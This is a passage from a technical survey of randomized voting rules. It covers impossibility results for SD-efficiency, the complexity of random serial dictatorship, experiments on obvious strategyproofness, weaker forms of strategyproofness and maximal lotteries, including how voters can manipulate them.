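They treated each option's probability in each election as an unknown number and wrote the conditions as inequalities. SD-efficiency is awkward to write as inequalities because it compares a lottery with infinitely many others. But whether a lottery is SD-efficient depends only on which options have positive probability, so they could express the condition as a list of sets of options that can't all have positive probability. They then used an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution, to search for a rule that met all the conditions.

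Four voters and four options allow 31,640,625 combinations of ballots. Treating all voters alike and all options alike reduces these to 60,865 distinct cases, which was still too many. The researchers therefore started from one election and added only the elections that voters could reach from it through a few small lies. Within minutes, the solver found that no rule could satisfy the conditions. The proof uses 47 elections and 94 constraints, and the proof checker Isabelle confirmed it. The result extends to larger elections because extra voters can be indifferent among all the options and everyone can rank extra options last.

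The written version of this proof took 14 pages and was very hard for a person to check. Brandt and Lederer later found a proof that uses 13 elections and takes less than two pages.

The size conditions matter because random serial dictatorship meets all the requirements when there are at most three options, or at most three voters and at most five options. Anonymity is necessary, since a serial dictatorship with a fixed order meets the other requirements. Brandl and colleagues did not know whether neutrality is also necessary.

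The theorem applies to rules that must handle every possible ballot with ties, and assignment problems produce only some of those ballots. When people rank the objects strictly and each receives at most one, probabilistic serial is both SD-efficient and weakly strategyproof. The impossibility is therefore more serious for general voting than for assignment, where people most often use random serial dictatorship.

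Random serial dictatorship satisfies every condition if ex post efficiency replaces SD-efficiency, so the impossibility no longer holds. But this requires giving options unequal probabilities. Brandt and Lederer also study rules that choose a set of options and give each an equal chance. With at least three voters and three options, any such rule that is weakly strategyproof and ex post efficient always draws from the favorites of the same one or two voters.

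### Easy to run, hard to calculate

Anyone can run random serial dictatorship by drawing names from a hat, but the exact probabilities are hard to compute. Ten voters have 3,628,800 possible orders, and Aziz, Brandt and Brill prove that computing the probabilities is #P-complete for both voting and assignment. Computer scientists regard this as strong evidence that no algorithm can do it quickly for every input.

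Their proof for voting uses ballots that divide the options into good and bad ones. Some voters like an option a and reject a few of the other options, while a's opponents reject only a. Then a wins exactly when the voters who come before the first opponent have together rejected every other option. The probability that a wins therefore depends on how many groups of voters together reject all the other options, and counting such groups is a known hard problem. Varying the number of opponents gives enough equations to recover the count for every group size, so a fast way to compute the probabilities would also give a fast way to count the groups.

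Checking whether an option has any chance of winning is easy, though. An algorithm can build an order one voter at a time, always adding a voter whose favorites among the remaining options include this one. If every voter gets a turn, the option wins in that order. If at some point no remaining voter qualifies, no order elects it.

*Parametrized Algorithms for Random Serial Dictatorship* (Aziz and Mestre, 2014) gives faster ways to compute the exact probabilities when there are few options or few types of ballot. Running the draw many times also estimates the probabilities to within a small margin, though this works poorly for very small ones. Making a single decision doesn't require the exact probabilities, but they matter if the lottery represents shares of time or money, or if voters want to know their chances in advance.

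In *Rank Maximal Equal Contribution*, Aziz, Luo and Rizkallah (2017) propose a rule whose probabilities are easy to compute. Each of the n voters gives 1/n of the probability to their favorites. A voter with several favorites supports the ones that the most voters rank first, with second and lower places breaking ties. In the four-voter election at the start, voter 1 supports a rather than c and voter 2 supports b rather than d, which gives the better lottery 1/2 a + 1/2 b.

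The rule is anonymous, neutral and ex post efficient, and with up to four voters and four options it is always SD-efficient. By the theorem of Brandl and colleagues, it therefore can't be even weakly strategyproof. This means that in some election with four voters and four options, a voter can gain by lying, no matter what their utilities are.

### Do people tell the truth?

A strategyproof rule encourages honesty only if people understand that lying can't help them. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) used a laboratory experiment to compare two versions of random serial dictatorship that should, in theory, have had the same results.

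Groups of four played for four money prizes, with values drawn without repetition from $0, $0.25, $0.50, $0.75, $1.00 and $1.25. Everyone could see the values, so the right ranking was clear. Each player learned a random priority score, and the player with the highest score went first. In the sealed version, all four players submitted ranked lists at once and a computer handed out the prizes. In the other version, they took turns picking from the remaining prizes. Eighteen groups played each version for ten rounds.

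| Games that did not end as honest play would have | Sealed rankings | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–5 | 43.3% | 7.8% |
| Rounds 6–10 | 28.9% | 6.7% |
| All rounds | 36% | 7% |

In the sealed version, 29% of the lists contained a mistake. The most common mistake was swapping the two most valuable prizes, which happened in 18% of the incorrect lists. Players may have thought that they were unlikely to get the best prize and should not waste their first place on it. Under this rule, listing an unavailable prize does not hurt a player's chances at the others, because the computer moves on to the next one on the list. The sealed version had fewer wrong outcomes in later rounds, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

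Li explains the difference with a stricter standard, obvious strategyproofness. At the first point where a player could depart from honest play, the worst possible result of honesty must be at least as good as the best possible result of departing from it. Taking turns meets this standard because picking the best remaining prize guarantees getting it, and any other pick gives something no better. The sealed version fails it because a player who swaps the top two prizes might still get the second-best, while one who ranks them honestly might end up with the third-best. To see that honesty is still the best choice, the player has to compare the honest and swapped lists separately for each way the others might play.

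The stakes were small, and Li's instructions deliberately gave no advice on how to play. An organizer could tell people that honesty is best, but Li points out that people who don't understand a procedure may have good reason to doubt this. Everyone in this game also wanted the same prizes, whereas people often want different rooms or schools. But Li found a similar gap in two pairs of auctions, where the players valued the prize differently. Their mistakes were larger with sealed bids than with a price that rose until only one bidder was left.

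Pycia and Troyan (2023) report that an earlier version of their paper characterized random serial dictatorship as the only obviously strategyproof, efficient and symmetric rule. Under ordinary strategyproofness, which is less strict, it is not the only such rule in larger assignment problems. *Obvious Dominance and Random Priority* explains that the rule is obviously strategyproof because, once the order has been drawn at random, each person moves only once and chooses from a set that later players can't change.

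*Strategy-Proofness of Stochastic Assignment Mechanisms* (Schmelzer, 2018) compares random serial dictatorship with top trading cycles, in which people receive random objects and then trade them in rings. The two methods give everyone the same chances if people are honest, but the serial dictatorship performed better in the experiment. Li proves that no procedure for top trading cycles is obviously strategyproof when there are three or more people.

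Taking turns also works for ordinary votes. The organizer first draws the order, then asks each voter in turn which of the remaining options to keep. A voter who answers honestly guarantees that one of their favorites among those options wins. The organizer can stop once one option is left, so if the first voter has a single favorite, nobody else needs to vote.

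## Weaker meanings of "no incentive to lie"

Gibbard counts a lie as beneficial if it raises expected utility on at least one utility scale that fits the voter's ranking, so a rule can fail even if no actual voter would gain from lying. The Condorcet rule fails in this way in the five-voter election, where the lie changes the outcome from c for certain to an even lottery and only voters who value c little enough gain from it.

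Strategyproofness can be weakened in several ways. A weaker condition can rule out only lies that benefit a voter under every utility function consistent with their ranking, it can remove the incentive to lie only for voters whose utilities have a certain shape, or it can let any voter gain by lying, but only up to a limit. All three conditions allow rules that Gibbard's theorem excludes, at least when voters rank the options without ties.

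### Lies that pay whatever the voter's utilities

A rule is weakly strategyproof if no lie produces a lottery that strictly dominates the lottery from an honest vote. The Condorcet rule meets this condition, because the even lottery does not dominate getting c for certain. The most-first-choices rule with ties broken by lot does not meet it, because the voter who ranks c, a, b gains on every scale by putting a first.

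Brandt and Lederer found a large family of weakly strategyproof rules, which they call score-based. Such a rule gives each option x a score s(x) of zero or more and makes the probabilities proportional to the scores:

p(x) = s(x) / (sum of all the options' scores)

The scores may depend on the ballots in many ways, but they must meet three conditions whenever a voter lifts an option y over the option x immediately above it:

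- The scores of all other options stay the same.
- The score of y does not fall.
- If the score of y stays the same, so does the score of x.

One option at a time may also have an infinite score, which makes it certain to win. Some exceptions to the third condition apply in this case. The Condorcet rule belongs to the family because it gives a Condorcet winner an infinite score and every other option a score of 1.

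Gibbard's two conditions, localized and nonperverse, restrict the probabilities in a similar way, but they also require x to lose exactly as much probability as y gains. Every strategyproof rule is therefore score-based, with its probabilities as the scores. Score-based rules are less restricted because the gain and the loss need not be equal.

The number of first choices and the Copeland score, which is the number of head-to-head votes an option wins, both meet the three conditions. Either score raised to a power k also meets them. In the five-voter election, a, b and c have 2, 2 and 1 first choices and Copeland scores of 1, 0 and 2.

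| Power k | Lottery from first choices (a, b, c) | Lottery from Copeland scores (a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40%, 40%, 20% | 33.3%, 0, 66.7% |
| 2 | 44.4%, 44.4%, 11.1% | 20%, 0, 80% |
| 5 | 49.2%, 49.2%, 1.5% | 3%, 0, 97% |
| 10 | 49.98%, 49.98%, 0.05% | 0.1%, 0, 99.9% |

As k grows, the lottery converges to electing the highest-scoring option, with ties broken by an even draw. Only the k = 1 lotteries, random dictatorship and the random-pair rule, are fully strategyproof.

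To see why score-based rules are weakly strategyproof, suppose that all scores are positive and finite. A lie cannot raise the score of the voter's favorite, because swaps that never move the favorite up can turn the honest ballot into the false one. If the lie raises the total score, the favorite's share therefore shrinks. A lie cannot lower the score of the voter's last choice either, so if it lowers the total, the last choice's share grows. If the total stays the same, the first option in the voter's true ranking whose score changes must have a lower score, so the voter has a smaller chance of getting this option or a better one. In each case some part of the lottery gets worse for the voter, so the false lottery cannot dominate the honest one.

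Weak strategyproofness can guarantee very little, though. Suppose each option's chance of winning is proportional to the tenth power of its number of first choices, and a voter who ranks c, a, b puts a first instead. The numbers of first choices for a, b and c change from 2, 2, 1 to 3, 2, 0. The chance of a rises from 50% to 98%, while the voter loses a 0.05% chance of c. If c is worth 1 to the voter and b is worth 0, the voter gains by lying whenever a is worth more than about 0.001. Nearly everyone with this ranking would gain, but the rule still counts as weakly strategyproof because a few would not. Brandt objected to Gibbard's definition because contrived utilities can disqualify a rule, but here they allow a rule to qualify.

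Some weakly strategyproof rules are not score-based. The omninomination rule gives equal probability to every option that at least one voter ranks first. Brandt and Lederer prove that a rule based only on first choices is weakly strategyproof if and only if a voter who changes the lottery by naming an option other than their favorite always lowers the favorite's probability. Omninomination meets this condition because naming another option either removes the favorite from the lottery, adds a rival to it, or changes nothing. A variant elects any option that more than half of the voters rank first and uses omninomination otherwise.

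### Condorcet winners and dominated options together

A weakly strategyproof rule can always elect the Condorcet winner or always avoid dominated options, and in small elections it can do both. With up to four voters, for example, a rule can elect the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise draw evenly from the first choices. Brandt and Lederer conjecture that no weakly strategyproof rule does both in general, and they prove this for two common types of rule.

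Even-chance rules select a set of options and give each the same probability, which makes them easy to understand and carry out. With at least five options and an odd number of voters (at least five), no even-chance rule has all three of these properties: it is weakly strategyproof, it is ex post efficient, and it always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one.

Pairwise rules use only the majority margins, as most rules that elect Condorcet winners do. With at least five options, no neutral pairwise rule is both weakly strategyproof and ex post efficient. The proof ends with three voters who rank the options a, b, e, c, d; b, c, e, a, d; and e, c, a, b, d. For these rankings, the conditions force an even lottery over a, b and e. If the second voter swaps e and a, the conditions force an even lottery over a, b and c instead. The lie moves a one-third chance from e, that voter's third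 choice, to c, their second choice, and changes nothing else.

These impossibilities matter little in practice, because a rule can come extremely close to both goals. One such rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise chooses each option with probability proportional to a high power k of its Copeland score. If everyone ranks x above y, then x beats y and every option that y beats, so x's Copeland score is at least one point higher than y's. With ten options and k = 100, this keeps the probability of any dominated option below four in a million. The weakness of the promise to voters is a more serious drawback. If ballots may contain ties, even this promise is incompatible with SD-efficiency for anonymous and neutral rules.

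### Protecting voters who have a clear favorite

Lederer instead specifies which voters must have no incentive to lie. The designer chooses a set of utility scales, and the rule must ensure that no voter whose utilities belong to the set can raise their expected utility by lying. If the set contains every scale, this is Gibbard's definition.

Lederer's k-random dictatorship uses less chance when the ballots point to a clear winner. It elects an option outright if all but at most k voters rank it first, where k is less than half the number of voters. Otherwise it draws a ballot at random, like the ordinary random dictatorship.

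Suppose there are 100 voters and k = 5. Option x has 94 first choices, z has five, and the last voter ranks y first, x second and z last. An honest ballot leads to a draw that gives x 94%, y 1% and z 5%. If the voter names x instead, x has 95 first choices and wins for certain. The lie replaces a 1% chance of y with x, which hurts the voter, and a 5% chance of z with x, which helps. Write u(1), u(2) and u(m) for the values of the voter's first, second and last choices. Honesty is at least as good exactly when

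u(1) − u(2) ≥ k(u(2) − u(m))

Lederer shows that this is the worst case, so the rule is strategyproof for all voters who meet the condition. The number of voters cancels out. If a voter values the best option at 1 and the worst at 0, the second choice may be worth at most 1/(k + 1), which is 1/2 for k = 1, 1/6 for k = 5 and 1/50 for k = 49. In the example, a voter who values x at 0.1 gets 0.104 by voting honestly and 0.1 by lying. A voter who values x at 0.5 gets 0.48 by voting honestly and 0.5 by lying.

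Electing every option that a majority ranks first would therefore protect almost nobody in a large electorate. The variant of omninomination that elects majority favorites does better. However many voters there are, it is strategyproof for those who value their second choice no more than the average of all the options. With ten options, if the first choice is worth 1 and everything below second place is worth 0, the second choice may be worth up to 1/9.

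Lederer concedes that these rules feel somewhat ad hoc, since they only adjust random dictatorship, but shows that much better ones are hard to find. No rule that uses only how often each option appears in each place on the ballots can always elect an option that all but one voter rank first and also protect voters who fail the condition for k = 1. The condition for the omninomination variant is likewise the limit when k ≥ m − 2. Other kinds of rules can go further. Lederer used a computer to find one for four voters and three options that elects any option with three first choices and protects everyone who values their second choice between 1/3 and 2/3. It sometimes produces lotteries with probabilities such as 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and Lederer sees little value in more rules of this kind.

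With four or more options, no rule that always elects the Condorcet winner is strategyproof for five voters, seven voters or any number from nine up. This holds even if strategyproofness is required for only a single scale, which sets how much every voter values each place in their ranking. Such a rule can therefore give a voter a reason to lie even when the designer knows those values exactly.

The proof has two cases. In the first, second place is worth u(2) > 1/2, on a scale where first place is worth 1 and last place 0. Take three voters with the rankings x, y, …, z; y, z, …, x; and z, x, …, y. Each can make their second choice the Condorcet winner by moving it to the top, so they will all vote honestly only if the resulting lottery is worth at least u(2) to each of them. But x, y and z each appear once in first, second and last place, so each is worth (1 + u(2))/3 to the three voters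 on average, which is less than u(2). The other options are worth less than u(2) to every voter, so any lottery is worth less than u(2) to at least one of them.

If second place is worth 1/2 or less and there are four or more options, next-to-last place is worth less than 1/2. Lederer constructs elections in which the Condorcet winner is some voter's next-to-last choice, and that voter can create a majority cycle by lying. At least one of these voters must prefer the resulting lottery.

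With three options, second place is also next-to-last, and neither argument applies if voters value that option at exactly 1/2. The Condorcet rule is then strategyproof, because an even lottery over all three options is worth as much as the middle one. But a designer can't count on every voter to value the middle option exactly halfway between the other two.

The incentive to lie is hardest to remove for voters who barely distinguish between their top two options. If u(1) − u(2) is at most δ/2 times u(2) − u(3), no ex post efficient rule that removes these voters' incentive to lie can guarantee a probability of ℓ/n + δ to every option that ℓ of the n voters rank first. For example, with three options worth 1, 0.991 and 0 to a voter, such a rule cannot guarantee a 92% chance to an option with 90% of the first choices, while ordinary random dictatorship guarantees it 90%.

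Lederer argues that some utilities are implausible because voters seldom value very different options almost equally. But ballots often contain similar options, such as two candidates from one party or two drafts of the same text. The condition also fails for voters who think highly of a compromise, so Lederer's rules protect the voters to whom a compromise matters least.

### Putting a limit on the gain

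The third relaxation lets voters gain from lying, but only slightly. Birrell and Pass (2011), in *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting*, put each voter's utilities between 0 and 1 and call a rule ε-strategyproof if no lie raises a voter's expected utility by more than ε. A gain of 1 would mean getting the first choice for certain instead of the last. The definition needs a fixed range of utilities, because doubling a voter's utilities also doubles the gain. Birrell and Pass argue that people may not bother to lie for a small gain if lying troubles their conscience or a useful lie is hard to find.

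*The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* proves that a rule is ε-strategyproof exactly when, for every r, no lie raises a voter's chance of getting one of their top r options by more than ε. The bound can therefore be checked without trying every utility scale. This condition is stochastic dominance with a slack of ε, and setting ε = 0 gives Gibbard's definition. Under the Condorcet rule, the lie in the five-voter election raises the chance of a from 0 to 1/3, so ε is at least 1/3. When first-choice counts are raised to the tenth power, the lie described earlier raises the chance of c or a from 50% to 98%, so ε is at least 0.48. A weakly strategyproof rule can thus still give voters a large gain from lying.

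Birrell and Pass show how to turn any rule without chance into an ε-strategyproof one by adding noise. For each option x, let d(x) be the smallest number of ballots that would have to change for x to win under the original rule. The new rule makes the probability of x proportional to

1 − d(x)/D, or 0 if this is negative, where D = m(m + 1 + ε)/ε

A single ballot changes each d(x) by at most 1, so it changes the probabilities very little. In Birrell and Pass's example of an election with 100 million voters, three options and ε = 0.001, D is about 12,000. An option that would need more than D ballots to change in order to win therefore has no chance of being chosen.

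Suppose the original rule elects the option with the most first choices. If the runner-up is 12,000 votes behind and the third option much further back, about 6,000 voters would have to switch from the leader to the runner-up to change the result. With this lead, the leader wins with probability 2/3 and the runner-up with probability 1/3. Birrell and Pass say that a lead of 12,500 votes makes victory certain. But each switch reduces the lead by two, so the safe lead is about 24,000, which is still only 0.024% of the electorate.

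The noise matters more if voters can coordinate. To limit the total gain of any group of t voters to ε, D must be roughly t² times as large. For groups of ten, this is about 1.2 million ballots in the same election.

An ε-strategyproof rule cannot match the original winner with high probability in every election. If the original rule is not a dictatorship and can elect at least three options, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that some voter can lie to change the winner from y to an option x that the voter prefers. Suppose a randomized rule matches the original with probability p, whether this voter is honest or lies. If the voter values everything ranked above y at almost 1 and everything else at almost 0, honesty gives an expected value of at most about 1 − p, and lying gives at least about p. Lying therefore gains the voter at least about 2p − 1, or 0.4 if p = 0.7. The noise has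 to make the winner uncertain near ties, where a single ballot can change the result.

Birrell and Pass also state that, for ε below 1/(nm³), only Gibbard's mixtures of unilateral and duple rules are ε-strategyproof, but this cannot be right as stated. A counterexample is the rule that runs random dictatorship with probability 1 − ε and otherwise elects the option with the most first choices. Lying never helps in the first case and gains a voter at most 1 in the second, so the expected gain is at most ε, and the rule is ε-strategyproof however small ε is. The rule always elects a unanimous favorite. The only mixtures of Gibbard's type that do so are random dictatorships, and this rule is not one. The proof fails because it considers only voters with evenly spaced utilities, while Gibbard's theorem requires that no voter can gain by lying, whatever their utilities.

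### The frontier between manipulability and performance

Mixtures like this one are also central to finding the best compromise between honesty and other goals. *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* defines a rule's manipulability as the smallest ε for which it is ε-strategyproof, and its deficit as how far it falls short of a chosen goal in the election where it does worst. The frontier gives the lowest possible deficit for each level of manipulability.

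In the simplest computed case, three voters choose among three options, and the goal is to elect the option with the most first choices. The deficit is the largest possible gap between the top option's share of first choices and the winner's expected share.

| Rule | Manipulability | Deficit |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 0 | 1/9 |
| Fair coin flip between the two rules | 1/6 | 1/18 |
| Most first choices, ties broken evenly | 1/3 | 0 |

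In a group of three, random dictatorship does worst when first choices split two to one. The top option's share is 2/3 and the winner's expected share is 2/3 · 2/3 + 1/3 · 1/3 = 5/9, so the deficit is 1/9. The most-first-choices rule is most open to lies in a three-way tie, where a voter who names their second choice raises the chance of getting one of their top two from 2/3 to 1, a gain of 1/3. Mixtures of the two rules have the smallest possible deficit at every manipulability between 0 and 1/3. At a manipulability of 1/6, that deficit is 1/18. Halving random dictatorship's deficit therefore means accepting lies that gain up to a sixth of the difference between a voter's best and worst options.

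Mixing two rules gives a rule whose manipulability and deficit are at most the averages of theirs. The frontier therefore never rises above a straight line between two of its points, so the first increases in ε reduce the deficit at least as much, per unit of ε, as later ones. When the goal is to elect the option with the fewest last places, the early increases reduce it strictly more. With three voters and three options, the random-pair rule is best at ε = 0, and meeting the goal perfectly requires ε = 1/2. The frontier bends at ε = 1/21 and ε = 1/12, where the best rules were found by computer and have no obvious interpretation.

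Calculations for three options and up to 18 voters suggest that both frontiers move toward the ideal corner as the group grows. The paper conjectures that large groups can have rules that are almost strategyproof and almost perfect by either measure. The conjecture follows from the noise construction. When ε and the number of options are fixed, every possible winner is within a fixed number of ballots of the best option, which becomes a negligible share of the electorate as it grows.

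### What a designer can promise without knowing utilities

A designer cannot tell from rankings alone whether voters meet Lederer's condition, and would need outside evidence that they have clear favorites. The guarantee would fail if even a few voters liked their second choice nearly as much as their first. Weak strategyproofness holds for everyone, but it deters only voters who refuse to lie unless the lie is guaranteed to help them on every utility scale that fits their ranking. People who know little about their preferences beyond their ranking may be this cautious, but a voter who knows that a is a good second choice and b a disaster has no reason to be.

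The ε bound also holds for every voter, and a designer can calculate it from the rule alone. Whether ε is small enough to ignore depends on the decision. A thousandth of the distance between the best and worst outcomes may be trivial when a club picks a restaurant and substantial when people are choosing a medical policy. The noise construction also meets the bound by giving each ballot little effect on the result, so a voter who switches from any other ballot to an honest one gains at most ε too. Someone willing to vote for such a small benefit might also be willing to lie for one.

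Measuring the gain from lying as a ratio avoids a fixed range of utilities but needs a meaningful zero, which rankings alone don't provide. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, 2026) studies a setting with such a zero, where voters approve projects and care about the share of a budget those projects receive. It shows that under a rule that maximizes the product of the voters' utilities, no voter can more than double their utility by lying.

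For rules without chance, *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) measures the incentive to lie without using utilities. It counts how many extra copies of a voter's honest ballot would achieve at least as much as the best lie. In the five-voter election, with the a–b tie going to b, the voter who ranks c, a, b can elect a by lying. One extra honest copy leaves all three options tied, so b might still win, but two copies elect c. In general, the most-first-choices rule needs about half as many copies as there are voters. Electing the option with the highest Borda score needs only m − 2 copies for m options, however many people vote. No anonymous rule under which every option can win guarantees a smaller number across electorates of all sizes. The measure can be used to compare rules, but it doesn't show that honesty is safe, since most voters have no extra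 ballots to cast.

Only full strategyproofness lets a designer truthfully tell every voter that lying cannot help. With three or more options, random dictatorship is the only strategyproof rule that never lets a dominated option win. In a small group, the weaker guarantees require either knowing the voters' utilities or tolerating sizable gains from lying. In a very large electorate, the ε bound is the most useful weaker guarantee because it covers voters with any utilities, and the noise it requires affects the result only when the race is close.

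## Maximal lotteries: the rule that no other lottery beats

When majorities form a cycle, the Condorcet rule picks among all the options with equal probability, even if one of them loses every head-to-head vote. Maximal lotteries use the same head-to-head votes but set the probabilities by the size of the majorities. Germain Kreweras described a version of the rule in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied it in detail in 1984. The rule follows majorities and is efficient, but it isn't strategyproof.

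### A game between two lotteries

Nine voters rank three options.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a | b | c |
| 4 | b | c | a |
| 3 | c | a | b |

Option a beats b by 5 to 4, b beats c by 6 to 3, and c beats a by 7 to 2, so there is no Condorcet winner. The matrix of majority margins records these results, with a minus sign for a defeat.

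| Margin of the row over the column | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | −5 |
| b | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| c | 5 | −3 | 0 |

Now imagine a game in which two players each name an option without seeing the other's choice. The player whose option loses the head-to-head vote pays the other player the margin. This is rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes. Anyone who always names the same option will lose to an opponent who names the option that beats it, so a good player has to choose at random. If one player draws from lottery p and the other from lottery q, the first player's average winnings are the expected majority margin of p over q:

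M(p, q) = sum over all options x and y of p(x) · q(y) · (margin of x over y)

A lottery p is maximal if M(p, q) is at least zero for every lottery q, which makes p an optimal strategy in this game. Both players have the same choices and payoffs, so neither can have an advantage, and John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 therefore guarantees that a maximal lottery exists. Linear programming can find one quickly, even with many options.

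In a cycle of three options, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins are 3 between b and c, 5 between c and a, and 1 between a and b, which add up to 9. The maximal lottery is therefore 1/3 a + 5/9 b + 1/9 c. To verify this, it is enough to check the lottery against each single option, because its margin over any other lottery is an average of these three:

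- **Against a:** 5/9 · (−1) + 1/9 · 5 = 0
- **Against b:** 1/3 · 1 + 1/9 · (−3) = 0
- **Against c:** 1/3 · (−5) + 5/9 · 3 = 0

Random dictatorship gives 2/9 a + 4/9 b + 3/9 c in this election. Its expected margin against b is 2/9 · 1 + 3/9 · (−3) = −7/9, so the lottery that always picks b beats it.

There is exactly one maximal lottery when the number of voters is odd and no ballot contains ties. If the number is even, there may be several. For example, if half the voters prefer a to b and the other half prefer b to a, every lottery over the two is maximal.

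Kreweras's version ignores the size of each majority and would give each option in the nine-voter election probability 1/3. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker show how crude this can be in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*. Suppose 49 voters rank c, a, b, 48 rank a, b, c, and 3 rank b, c, a. The majorities form a cycle, so the unweighted version elects b with probability 1/3, although 97 of the 100 voters prefer a to b. The weighted version elects b with probability only 4% and c with probability 94%. From here on, "maximal lottery" means the weighted version unless otherwise stated.

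### Majorities, efficiency and clones

If an option x beats every rival, then electing x with certainty beats any lottery that gives another option a chance. Electing x with certainty is therefore the only maximal lottery, so the rule always elects a Condorcet winner when one exists. In the five-voter election from the start of the report, it elects c.

Maximal lotteries are also SD-efficient. The expected margin of q over p is a sum with one term per voter. Each term is the probability that a draw from q gives that voter something better than a separate draw from p, minus the probability of the reverse. The term is at least zero if q dominates p for that voter, and positive if the dominance is strict. If q dominated p for every voter, strictly for at least one, the terms would add up to a positive number, so q would beat p and p would not be maximal.

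This argument also covers ballots with ties, where random serial dictatorship can fail. In the earlier four-voter election, that rule left everyone worse off than a coin flip between a and b. Those two options tie with each other and beat both c and d, so every maximal lottery in that election is a mixture of a and b. The unweighted version lacks this guarantee, although Brandl, Brandt and Stricker found no violations in their simulations.

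The rule's treatment of similar options is more unusual. Options are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other, as might happen with several drafts of one proposal. Replacing an option with a set of clones does not change the probability of any other option, and the clones divide the original option's probability as they would in an election among themselves. If b in the nine-voter election were split into two drafts and most voters preferred the first, that draft would get all of b's 5/9. If b were split into three drafts that beat one another in a cycle by equal margins, each would get 5/27.

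Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, call this property composition-consistency and pair it with population-consistency, which requires that if two separate electorates would each choose the same lottery, the combined electorate can choose it too. Maximal lotteries satisfy it because margins add when electorates are combined, so a lottery that doesn't lose to any option in either electorate doesn't lose to any in the two together.

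Without chance, no reasonably decisive rule has both properties. Rules that score options by their places on the ballots, like Borda's, satisfy population-consistency but mishandle clones. Several rules that elect Condorcet winners handle clones well, but none of them satisfies population-consistency. When lotteries are allowed, only the rule that returns the maximal lotteries has both properties. The theorem also assumes a few mild conditions, such as that the rule nearly always returns a single lottery and that a lone voter choosing between two options gets the preferred one.

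The hard part of the proof is showing that no other rule has both properties. Suppose a rule had both but returned a lottery that is not maximal. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig use the two properties to build, from that one election, a region of elections in which the rule returns an even lottery over the same few options. This region surrounds the election in which every ranking is equally common, and near that election the two properties also force the rule to elect any Condorcet winner. In part of the region, the rule must therefore return both the even lottery and the lottery that elects the Condorcet winner with certainty. This contradicts the assumption that the rule nearly always returns a single lottery.

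Both properties are needed. Random dictatorship satisfies population-consistency and keeps clones from affecting other options, but it does not divide probability among the clones in the required way. A variant of maximal lotteries that uses the cubes of the margins treats clones correctly but violates population-consistency.

The 2015 theorem describes an electorate only by the share of voters with each ranking. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, prove it for electorates with a finite number of voters, using a weaker continuity condition. They also show that the theorem depends on an unlimited supply of possible options. If the options can come only from a fixed list of four or more, other rules can also satisfy the conditions in their setting.

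The two properties protect against a dishonest organizer who might divide the electorate into convenient districts or add near-copies of a rival option, but they don't stop voters from lying about their preferences.

### How a voter can exploit a cycle

Suppose three voters have the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Each option beats one rival and loses to the other by 2 to 1, so the maximal lottery gives each option probability 1/3. If the first voter swaps a and b, then b beats both rivals by 2 to 1 and wins with certainty. If a is worth 1 to this voter, b is worth u and c is worth 0, the voter's expected utility is (1 + u)/3 from voting honestly and u from lying. The voter therefore gains by lying if b is worth more than half as much as a (u > 1/2).

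This lie does not help the voter on every utility scale, so weak strategyproofness would allow it. In the nine-voter election, however, a voter can gain on every scale by lying. Suppose one of the four voters who rank b, c, a submits c, b, a instead. The margin of b over c falls from 3 to 1, and the other two margins stay the same. The weights for a, b and c change from 3, 5 and 1 to 1, 5 and 1.

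| Lottery | b (voter's first choice) | c (second choice) | a (last choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest ballot | 5/9 = 56% | 1/9 = 11% | 3/9 = 33% |
| False ballot | 5/7 = 71% | 1/7 = 14% | 1/7 = 14% |

The voter makes their favorite more likely to win by ranking it second. The probability of a, the option the voter likes least, depends on the margin between b and c. Swapping b and c narrows that margin, which makes a less likely to win. The new lottery strictly dominates the honest one, so maximal lotteries are not even weakly strategyproof.

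Such lies are not rare in elections with cycles. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker prove that some voter can profit from one whenever every possible ranking appears on at least one ballot and every option loses at least one head-to-head vote. The unweighted version also permits such lies, but with strict rankings they require at least four options.

When ballots can contain ties, the impossibility theorem for SD-efficient rules means that no rule meeting its conditions can remove the incentive to lie. With strict ballots, random dictatorship is both SD-efficient and strategyproof, so the incentive to lie under maximal lotteries comes from the particular way they follow majorities.

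### Elections that are sure to have a Condorcet winner

Electing the Condorcet winner is strategyproof if every possible combination of ballots produces one. Suppose x wins when a voter is honest and y wins when the voter lies. Since x beat y before the lie and lost to y after it, the voter must have moved y above x on the ballot. The voter therefore truly prefers x and has made the result worse for themselves. The same reasoning covers a group of liars, because at least one of them must have moved y above x and so ends up worse off.

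In their work on super Condorcet domains, Brandt and colleagues consider an odd number of voters and assume a Condorcet winner is certain to exist. They show that the only strategyproof rules under which every option can win are then mixtures of dictatorships and the rule that elects the Condorcet winner. Always electing that winner is the only one of these rules that gives no voter a chance to dictate the outcome. A similar result holds for an even number of voters if a fixed ranking breaks majority ties.

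An organizer can seldom be certain that the ballots will not produce a cycle. The prospects are better when the options lie along a line, such as possible budget sizes, and voters like an option less the further it lies from their favorite in either direction. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's favorite is then the Condorcet winner. But dishonest ballots need not follow this pattern, so to rule out cycles the organizer would have to set an official order of the options and reject ballots that do not match it. Hoang (2017), in *Strategy-proofness of the randomized Condorcet voting system*, points out that this may be unacceptable in politics, where candidates may refuse to be placed on a line and voters may refuse to have their ballots restricted.

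### Voters who ask which lottery is likelier to do better

Another defense changes the assumption about how voters compare lotteries. Under pairwise-comparison preferences, a voter prefers lottery p to lottery q if, when one alternative is drawn independently from each, the voter is more likely to prefer the one from p than the one from q. A voter who ranks a above b above c would choose 1/2 a + 1/2 c over 2/3 b + 1/3 c, because the first lottery gives the better result with probability 1/2 and the worse one with probability 1/3. Stochastic dominance doesn't rank either of these lotteries above the other.

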